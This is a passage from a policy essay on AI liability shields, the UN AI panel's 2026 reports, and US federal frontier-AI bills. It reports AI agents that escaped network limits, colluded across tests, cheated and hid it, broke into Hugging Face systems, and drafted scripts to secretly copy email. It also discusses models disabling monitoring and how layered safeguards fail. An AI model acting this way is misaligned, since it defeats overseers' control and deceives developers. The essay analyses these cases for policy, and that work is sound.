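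The judgment-proof problem is another argument for a shield, at least for the largest disasters, because liability deters so little at that scale that a government might reasonably trade it for something that works better. The hypothetical developer with $50 billion in assets expects to pay only $0.5 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm from a $1 trillion disaster. If a legislature gave up that $0.5 billion for a precaution that halved the risk, it would reduce expected harm by $5 billion.

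SB 3444 made a much worse trade because it would have shielded developers from liability without requiring any particular precaution in return. The shield started at 100 casualties or $1 billion of property damage, when the developer could still pay in full. If a developer that can pay $10 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that large, the expected harm is $100 million, and liability makes the developer bear all of it. The shield would have removed that incentive to reduce the risk. Nuclear liability caps also limit what reactor owners pay, but the owners first have to provide billions of dollars for victims.

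The other arguments for SB 3444 were also weaker than they looked. The bill would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, so the certainty it offered might not have lasted. It also could not have made liability rules uniform nationwide, because other states have their own injury law. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI hopes that matching state laws will become the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". California, New York and Illinois have already adopted closely matching disclosure rules without shielding anyone from liability.

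Those three laws are the best reply to the argument about information, because a legislature doesn't have to grant immunity to get safety reports if it can require them. OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 suggests that at least one large developer can accept both audits and ordinary liability. A mandatory report may be less candid than one from a developer protected from liability, though SB 315 at least requires an auditor to check the report against internal records.

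A liability shield might still help to secure things that are hard to write into a statute, such as safety standards that change with the technology. California's SB 813, in its original form, offered protection in lawsuits to developers that obtained a certificate from a state-approved private body. But certifiers compete for customers, and the most lenient one may attract the most. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors when introduced in 2025. In 2026, Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot programme for independent verifiers, according to Transformer.

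A legislature that rewards certified developers could give them a presumption of reasonable care instead of immunity. In the water case, the families could then overcome that presumption, whether 20 or 150 people had died, by proving that the developer had skipped a test its competitors ran.

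## The United Nations after the AI agent incidents of 2026

A state such as Illinois can order audits because developers who do business there have to obey its laws. The UN's scientific panel on AI can only inform governments, which then decide whether to act. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, less than three weeks before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity by AI agents that had broken into another company's systems.

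### The preliminary report of July 2026

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half. Much of it concerns development, unequal access and present harms, including deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce whatever their users believe. The panel also warns that capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing risk, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", though the executive summary doesn't mention extinction. Novices might misuse AI in biotechnology or cyberattacks, or people might lose control of highly autonomous systems, which the panel says they lack reliable methods to control.

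Unlike the climate panel's reports, the executive summary also doesn't give a level of confidence for each finding, so readers have to judge from the wording. The panel treats criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks as documented. It says that AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, but only "in laboratory settings", and that catastrophe "may" happen. Better evidence is hard to get, according to the panel, because some models may recognise when they are being tested and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

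The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" that nobody has to endorse in full. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that it was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The report therefore shows what 40 people could accept but not how much they disagree. For example, all 40 could agree that the gap "may" lead to a catastrophe even if ten of them put the chance at 20% and the other thirty put it at 0.1%. The House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively evade control will become a significant risk.

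### The Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the limits on their network access. They sent messages between tests that were supposed to be separate, and they cheated and attempted to conceal the cheating. They also broke into some systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face without a person guiding each step, according to the UN panel's summary of its later brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation because some of the tasks were effectively impossible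 to complete as intended.

According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. The panel had warned on 1 July that several agents acting together might collude, but it based the warning on research, and nobody had yet told its members that agents were colluding at OpenAI.

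In September OpenAI reported six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. On 18 November it said that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

### Three conditions and three definitions

The panel released its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, Bengio said that loss of control could follow from "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". All three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

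These are nearly the same conditions as the tendency, ability and opportunity in the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs. The report concluded, from evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems lacked the abilities they would need to undermine human control. The two statements are compatible because the ability required depends on the goal. The incident shows that an agent can get past a company's security for a few days, which is enough to cheat on a test. To stay beyond human control, an agent would have to defeat everyone who tries to stop it, for as long as they keep trying, and the incident does not show that ability.

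The panel's definition of loss of control requires only that people can no longer reliably steer, restrain or halt an autonomous system. The Hugging Face incident counts as loss of control under some definitions but not others.

| Source | Loss of control means that | Does the incident count? |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system | Arguably, until OpenAI contained the agents |
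| EU Code of Practice | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Arguably, for the same period |
| International AI Safety Report | Regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible | No, because OpenAI stopped the agents |

Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and said that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. "Loss of control" is a fair description under the first two definitions, but anyone using the third will hear a much bigger claim than the evidence supports. A legislator who writes the term into a statute must also choose between these definitions. The broader ones would let a regulator act on an incident like this one, while the narrower one would exclude almost anything that people survive and repair.

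### What the incident says about extinction

The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal their developers did not give them. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel distinguishes this from ordinary error. A system that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more competent. But if a system consistently pursues the wrong goal, better planning can make the problem worse. This is a reason to doubt that greater capability alone will make agents safer.

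The incident is weaker evidence about whether people could stop such agents. The panel says that OpenAI's success in stopping them is no assurance that more capable systems could be stopped, but also that the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". That lesson makes it harder to accept in full the panel's most quoted conclusion, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". If OpenAI neglected basic precautions, the incident was a poor test of whether those precautions work. It would have been more alarming if the agents had defeated good security. The panel bases its conclusion partly on other research, and it is right to ask whether today's safeguards will hold once agents can understand and plan around them. The break-in at Hugging Face cannot settle that question.

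Extinction would require several further things that did not happen. The agents would have to survive attempts to shut them down, pursue a goal that involved killing people or depriving them of what they need to live, and have the means to do so everywhere. The agents at OpenAI apparently injured nobody, and they were trying to get a better result on a test.

The incident should lead even someone who thought loss of control unlikely to raise their estimate, though perhaps not by much. In the earlier example about the International AI Safety Report, one person put the chance of losing control at 20% and another at 0.2%. Suppose the incident leads the first person to raise the estimate for behaviour, one of the three conditions, from 50% to 90%, and the second from 10% to 50%. Their overall estimates rise to 36% and 1%. The second person's estimate is five times as high as before but still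 low, because the incident provides little evidence about whether future systems could overcome all resistance. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It doesn't predict that one will happen, and it doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

### Careless security or a fault in training

The panel's two explanations of the incident correspond to two kinds of liability. If the main problem was poor security, negligence law can deal with it. Hugging Face's lawyers could name the precautions that OpenAI skipped, show that other companies take them, and argue that they would have prevented the break-in.

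The panel's graver concern is that agents trained by today's methods may develop goals that nobody gave them, break safety rules they understand, and hide what they have done. Nobody has a reliable way to prevent this, so a plaintiff would struggle to name a precaution the developer should have taken, other than not training the agent. Weil proposed strict liability for such cases, while Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law could cover them if judges were willing to find the decision to go ahead with training unreasonable.

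A plaintiff could cite the panel's work to show that this kind of harm was foreseeable. After July 2026, a developer can hardly say that nobody expected agents to violate instructions, since a UN body wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees" that they would not. The panel's work would help much less with Weil's punitive damages for near misses, because a jury would have to estimate how likely the near miss was to become a disaster, and the panel declined to give any figure.

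Some critics think that describing AI agents as misbehaving draws attention away from the people who built them. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" unhelpfully makes software sound human and hides important issues. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* similarly objects that the panel's preliminary report leaves developers in the background by defining AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". The critics fear that governments will repeat this omission in policies based on the report.

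How the software is described would probably matter little in court, because an AI system cannot be a defendant and the victim has to sue a person or a company. The description could more easily mislead a legislator, for instance into funding research on strange machine behaviour when the immediate need was a rule about laboratory security. But the panel's September statements are less open to this criticism than its July definition, because they blame overlooked security and current training methods, and companies are responsible for both.

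### Safeguards from other dangerous industries

The panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage serious risks. Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* reports that the panel "wants" tighter limits on the tools agents can use, logs of their activity, monitoring of their behaviour and switches to shut them down. The panel's mandate excludes recommendations, so it offers these measures only as options for decision-makers.

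Engineers in these industries combine several safeguards so that one failure does not cause an accident. At OpenAI, according to the panel, four layers failed at once: test network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and the response. If each of four layers fails one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. Unlike a worn aircraft part, however, an agent could understand the whole arrangement well enough to plan around every layer. If one agent in 100 does, the chance of complete failure rises about a hundredfold, to about one in 100, even though each layer on its own is almost as reliable as before. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, warned that practices from aviation and medicine "may not be enough" for agents that are more autonomous and harder to monitor.

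Of the options, incident reporting has the best case for international action. The panel points out that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. If five laboratories in three countries each see an agent hide its activity once, each may attribute it to a bug, but someone who sees all five reports will suspect the laboratories' shared training methods.

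Existing laws would supply some of these reports. Under California's SB 53, the incident was reportable only if it met the law's criteria for deception. The panel's finding that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating suggests that the incident could have met them, since OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks and not trying to provoke deception. But a report to California does not automatically reach other governments whose companies may be affected. The panel had to rely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed, an investigation by the research organisation METR, and other published research. It could not have demanded the companies' records if they had disclosed nothing.

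### The precautionary argument

What should a government do with a warning that comes without a probability? The precautionary principle, which the EU's Code of Practice invokes, is one answer. Its best-known version, from the UN's Rio Declaration on the environment of 1992, covers only cost-effective measures. Applied to AI agents, the argument runs like this:

1. A severe loss of control could be irreversible.
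2. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is.
3. When harm may be serious or irreversible, uncertainty about its likelihood is no reason to delay cost-effective measures.
4. Governments should therefore take such measures now.

The panel's findings support the second premise. The panel also refuses to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety, which helps make the third premise plausible but is a weaker claim than the premise itself. Someone can agree that uncertainty is not evidence of safety and still want more evidence before paying for an expensive precaution. Newsom took roughly this position when he vetoed SB 1047.

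A government can't tell whether a measure is "cost-effective" without estimating how much it reduces the risk. In a hypothetical example, a rule that keeps agents under test more strictly isolated costs developers $200 million a year, and a severe loss of control would do $1 trillion of damage. The rule pays for itself if it reduces the chance of that disaster by 0.02 percentage points a year. A pause that costs $200 billion a year would have to reduce it by 20 percentage points. People whose estimates of the yearly risk range from 0.1% to 10% could all support the rule, provided they thought it would remove a fifth of the risk, but none of them could justify the pause on these numbers. The incident also strengthens the case for the cheaper rule more than the case for a pause, because it revealed a specific failure that better isolation might have prevented.

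A stronger version of the principle forbids an activity until developers have shown that it is safe. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence comes close to this. Since the panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, the stronger version would currently rule out training highly capable agents, and some of its supporters would welcome that.

The usual objection to precaution is that a delay may lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. The panel reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and that clinics with follow-up care saved thousands of them from blindness. This is a serious objection to a ban on all AI, but a weak one to a limit on highly autonomous agents, because that limit would still allow a system that only reads eye scans. The objection is stronger where the benefit depends on agents.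 The panel mentions automated chemistry laboratories in which agents have made the discovery of materials more than ten times faster, and a delay there would do real harm.

### How much alarm the panel should express

Panel members have warned against apocalyptic language, but the co-chairs' statements have sometimes been more dramatic than the report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quoted Ressa as saying at the report's launch that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. His statement is easier to defend because it describes what scientists don't know, although science can seldom give that guarantee for any powerful technology.

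Ressa also told the press conference that the future was not yet written and that there was still time to act. Bengio said that people could choose to develop AI that gave honest answers, even if this was not the most profitable approach. Both described dangers that people can still prevent, which is compatible with serious concern about extinction but not with the belief that it is inevitable.

The panel's choice of subject gives a little evidence on whether extinction-related worries displace present harms in institutions, which survey experiments could not test. In July, Ressa said that the members had discussed a brief on children, but the first brief they published was about loss of control. A major incident had happened in between, so the panel may only have been responding to the news, and it could still publish a brief on children. But its 40 experts work part-time and can write only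 a limited number of briefs, and they covered the more dramatic danger first.

### What the UN can do about it

At the July press conference, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio answered that policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide scientific evidence. The Global Dialogue, where governments meet to discuss the findings, is responsible for deciding what to do. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, a few days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

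The September brief produced a quicker political response. The same day, twenty-two countries, led by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister, adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". They indicated that an independent supervisory body was needed. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the declaration and noted a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene governments when AI passed certain capability thresholds.

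Convening governments is the easiest of these three tasks, since the UN can already do it whenever they are willing to come. Setting standards is harder because it requires agreement on what counts as a dangerous capability, which ministers promised at Seoul in 2024 and failed to deliver in Paris. Verification is harder still, since inspectors would need access to private data centres in countries that might not want them. The 22 countries also make up only about a ninth of the UN's membership.

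The Security Council took up the subject on 23 September, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed it. OpenAI's own failure had made the subject urgent, so Altman could tell the Council things that no independent expert knew, but the Council had no means of checking them.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, while the General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations. In 2004 the Council required all member states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. In theory it could likewise order governments to license AI developers. But the United States and China can each veto such a resolution, and even if it passed, national legislatures would have to write the licensing laws and national agencies would have to enforce them.

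The UN cannot itself make an AI developer pay for the harm it does or the risk it creates. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, so Hugging Face could not sue OpenAI there. Governments could negotiate a treaty that made developers liable for harm in other countries, as they did for nuclear accidents, but victims would still bring their claims in national courts.

An agreement between the United States and China could matter more than a text with many signatures. The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15%. The two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI in the same week as the Council meeting. If they accepted common limits on autonomous agents, those limits would cover most frontier development without the consent of the other 191 UN members. Those members would have little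 say in the limits, even though failures could affect them too. In the Hugging Face incident, one company's failure spread to another, and the next company affected might be in a different country.

The Global Dialogue will next meet at UN headquarters in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger safety measures*, and the panel's findings should inform it. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. It cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, agents in May 2027, ten months after the break-in, will be able to complete tasks about three to six times as long as those OpenAI's agents could manage in July 2026.

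## Federal bills in the United States, 2025 to December 2026

Most leading AI developers are American, so Congress could impose binding rules on them, while the UN can only inform them. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety, though legislators had written several bills and Anthropic had drafted another. The table compares five designs, none of which is known to give victims a new right to sue. They differ most in how close a disaster has to be before anyone can stop a model.

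| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Anthropic's AEGIS draft | Sanders-Casar ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with over 10^26 operations | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Catastrophic risk, definition unpublished | Same scale as FRONTIER, from fewer causes | Superintelligence, or signs of it |
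| Who decides | Department of Energy | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce and the courts, balance unsettled | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | A new Department of AI, and criminal courts |
| Standard | Developer complied with testing | "Adequate evidence" | "Reasonable" precautions | Imminent risk, burden of proof unpublished | The department's rules; for prison, the criminal standard |
| Remedy | No release without compliance, daily fines | Suspension for 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Blocked release | Suspension by court order | Ban, pause, up to 20 years in prison |
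| Developers' liability | No change reported | Unchanged | Unclear | Unchanged, if it follows Anthropic's framework | No change reported |
| State laws | No preemption reported | Overrides disclosure, audit and incident rules | Overrides rules on certain AI risks | Overrides disclosure, audit and incident rules | No preemption reported |

### Compulsory tests and a duty of care

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had both questioned Sam Altman in 2023, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start testing the largest models and require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss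 of control, "scheming behavior", and serious damage to civil liberties and competition. The bill therefore covers concerns from both sides of the debate over whether existential risk distracts from present harms.

The bill would require developers to comply with the testing programme before releasing a model. A developer that cooperated fully and got alarming results could apparently still release its model. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight, so legislators would not have to decide yet what to forbid.

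In 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill closer to California's vetoed SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would owe a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block the release of some models, and developers could challenge the decision in court.

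Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and the same uncertainty was the main difficulty with SB 1047. The power to demand proof would help, because a developer would have to justify its precautions before anyone was hurt. The effect on lawsuits is harder to predict, but victims might cite a breach of the federal duty as evidence of negligence unless the final text prevented this.

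The negotiators may have had different catastrophes in mind. Semafor quoted Cruz as saying he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which doesn't include loss of control. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the risks posed by AI systems". In September, Semafor considered their bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a much more detailed bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026. It uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 and gives larger developers more duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when releasing it and must report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least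 $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor each year. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

FRONTIER is stricter than the state laws in two ways. Developers must report a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, such as when a model escapes and runs on an outside server, a case SB 53 doesn't cover. Evaluators must also judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors check only whether the developer kept its promises.

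The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is the cost-benefit comparison that Posner wanted in 2004, and it would give extinction more weight than 50 deaths. At $13 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected cost of $104 billion. A model with $200 billion in expected benefits would pass at that probability but fail at one in 100,000, where the expected cost is $1.04 trillion. Evaluators have no reliable way to tell these probabilities apart and, as under SB 53, they might decide that extinction is not a material risk.

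The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days. During that time, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The developer could also ask the department for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence". A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

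Anyone who broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and could go to prison for up to ten years if the violation was wilful. Shavell had listed prison as one remedy for the judgment-proof problem.

FRONTIER leaves developers open to ordinary negligence and product liability claims, but victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed evaluator only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity is reasonable because an evaluator with $20 million in assets could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it also removes a reason for evaluators to be careful, so the government would have to rely on its power to revoke licences.

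### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing legislators its own draft bill, AEGIS. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays the main terms. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. A model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would not qualify, although it could under FRONTIER.

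Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency or officer could suspend a model.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Requiring a judge's approval also has a civil-liberties justification, because officials who can halt a product on their own authority might use that power against a company they dislike. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and US export controls halted access to two of its models from 12 to 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The company therefore has a commercial interest in limiting who can stop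 a model, but that interest does not weaken the argument for judicial approval.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but said it was weaker than FRONTIER. The extra step before a suspension is one reason to think it is weaker. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so the delay might be short, but the judge would also have to be persuaded by technical evidence that even specialists dispute.

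The draft is also narrower than the policy paper behind it, Anthropic's June framework. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework included a fourth danger, AI systems that accelerate AI development. The draft's reported grounds for stopping a model do not include it.

Supporters can argue that AEGIS leaves liability unchanged. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) holds that complying with federal rules should not itself give a developer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. If the AEGIS draft follows this principle, it would differ greatly from Illinois's SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed, and from Senator Lummis's RISE Act.

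The claim is probably right about the law but less certain as a prediction of what would happen in court. A developer facing a negligence suit could tell the jury that registered evaluators had examined its model and that nobody had asked a judge to stop it. The jury might find this persuasive even without a legal presumption. An evaluator's report that warned of the danger would help the victims instead. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft, so the public could not check its effect on liability.

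### The ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that the second definition also covers humanity's destruction.

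The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need the department's approval before deployment. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

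A precursor test lets a regulator look for warning signs, which answers one practical objection to banning something that does not exist. But existing models may already show those signs. In experiments described in the *International AI Safety Report*, models made false statements about what they had done. A prosecutor might also argue that current models match people across "a broad range" of tasks. Some supporters would be happy to stop current frontier development, but US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

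Several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### A credible risk that is not imminent

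In a hypothetical case, a very large developer has trained a model that sometimes disables the company's monitoring. Its evaluators do not expect the model to escape soon, but they estimate a 2% chance that it will escape and kill more than 50 people in the next two years. The table shows who could act under each text if it were already law.

| What has happened | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft, as reported | Sanders-Casar ban |
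|---|---|---|---|
| The developer plans the training run | It must already follow its safety framework | It must already have a safety framework | The pause forbids it, or the department requires a plan |
| Evaluators find the 2% risk | Developer must answer; no emergency order | Developer publishes its findings; no suspension | Illegal if the model can deceive people or modify itself |
| Evaluators find an imminent risk | Secretary can suspend the model at once | Commerce can ask a judge to suspend it | Still illegal |

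Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Department and the developer would receive the evaluators' report at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe the corrections it had made or planned, and the evaluators would have another seven days to give an opinion on them. By day 30, the department would also have that opinion, and the public would have a redacted version of the original report. The department could order another assessment at any time.

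The bill does not expressly require the developer to make the corrections, though the department's regulations might. If the developer answered on time, it could continue even if its evaluators replied that its plan was inadequate. The Attorney General could sue if the developer broke its own framework, but would have little to enforce if the framework made only a vague promise to stop using any model that disables monitoring.

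If the evaluators later decided that the risk was imminent, they would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model the same day. That might be too late, because a model that can copy itself to other servers may need only minutes to do so.

A determined Secretary might act before a disaster is close. FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and the Secretary could argue that a 2% risk over two years is already present. The developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, because every credible risk is present in that sense. The developer probably has the better argument, since the bill distinguishes between inadequate precautions in general and those that pose an imminent risk. Congress could settle the question by stating whether the harm itself has to be close, or only the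 risk of it.

AEGIS would leave officials fewer options. The developer would have to publish its test findings, but the Commerce Department could not go to court over a risk that was not imminent. The reported text also bars every other agency from suspending the model. FRONTIER's similar restriction, which expressly binds the President, covers only actions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls or another law on different grounds.

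Under the ban, nobody would have to estimate the 2%. If the model's interference with monitoring amounted to deceiving people, the developer would break the law, and its managers might face prosecution. The ban would also apply to a model that told harmless lies and had no realistic chance of escaping.

### How the words shape the powers

Sanders and Casar's bill is the only one of the five known to make humanity's disempowerment part of its legal trigger. No court could act after such a disaster, so the bill's remedies have to prevent the system from existing and punish building it. Representative Ro Khanna plans a related bill that would treat deploying AI that destroys civilian populations as a crime against humanity, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Courts could impose that penalty after a massacre, but only if humanity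 survived. Khanna's bill would also penalise employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, and prosecutors could bring those charges before anybody died.

FRONTIER and AEGIS rely on a standard of "imminent catastrophe", which gives the government less power than "unreasonable risk", the phrase in SB 1047. An unreasonable risk could have justified a court order even if the disaster was five years away.

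There are sound reasons to require imminence. Suspending a model can cost its developer billions of dollars and cut off customers who depend on it, so officials should need a strong justification, especially if they can act before a hearing. A distant risk also leaves time for less drastic measures.

The imminence requirement works badly for a constant risk. A 2% chance of disaster spread evenly over two years is less than 0.1% in any month, and it is no more imminent on the last day than on the first. If ten developers each used a model with an independent 2% risk over that period, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%, yet there might never be grounds for an emergency order against any one model. The irreversibility argument favours acting before the danger is close, when the government has the least power under an imminence rule. A compromise would let officials order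 specific corrections for credible risks and reserve suspensions for imminent ones.

### Who sets the minimum

Supporters of federal regulation have disagreed about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, as much as about any safety rule. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan said the draft would protect workers and hold the most powerful systems to account. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that the Great American AI Act, FRONTIER's forerunner, was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

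FRONTIER would preempt state law only on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but the preemption has no expiry date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws targeted. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. This argument is weaker than it would have been in 2024, because the three states have adopted closely matching laws. It would strengthen if other states adopted different rules.

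A state could still pass laws to protect children or regulate how businesses use AI. Strict liability for developers and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models also seem to fall outside the three preempted subjects. If courts agreed, FRONTIER would override California's SB 53 but not a revived SB 1047. Developers might well lobby Congress to preempt that kind of law too.

The larger problem is that FRONTIER's preemption covers more developers than its safety duties do. Suppose a company trains a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. The company would have no safety duties under FRONTIER, but states could not require it to publish its tests, hire an auditor or report incidents. The department may raise the threshold but not lower it, so the gap could grow as training becomes more efficient. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security fits FRONTIER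 better than it fitted SB 1047, which left other states free to act.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that AEGIS would override state rules on the same three subjects, and that Democrats have largely resisted overriding state rules. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so whether its position is consistent depends on whether AEGIS counts as a strong federal law.

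Trahan has since been rewriting FRONTIER. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would preempt only less strict state laws, so federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. The redraft would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A federal minimum would solve the problem of dangerous models below the threshold if state rules for them counted as stricter than having no rules. However, it would give up the uniformity that Obernolte wants.

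### The case against new federal rules

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him. Two days later Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

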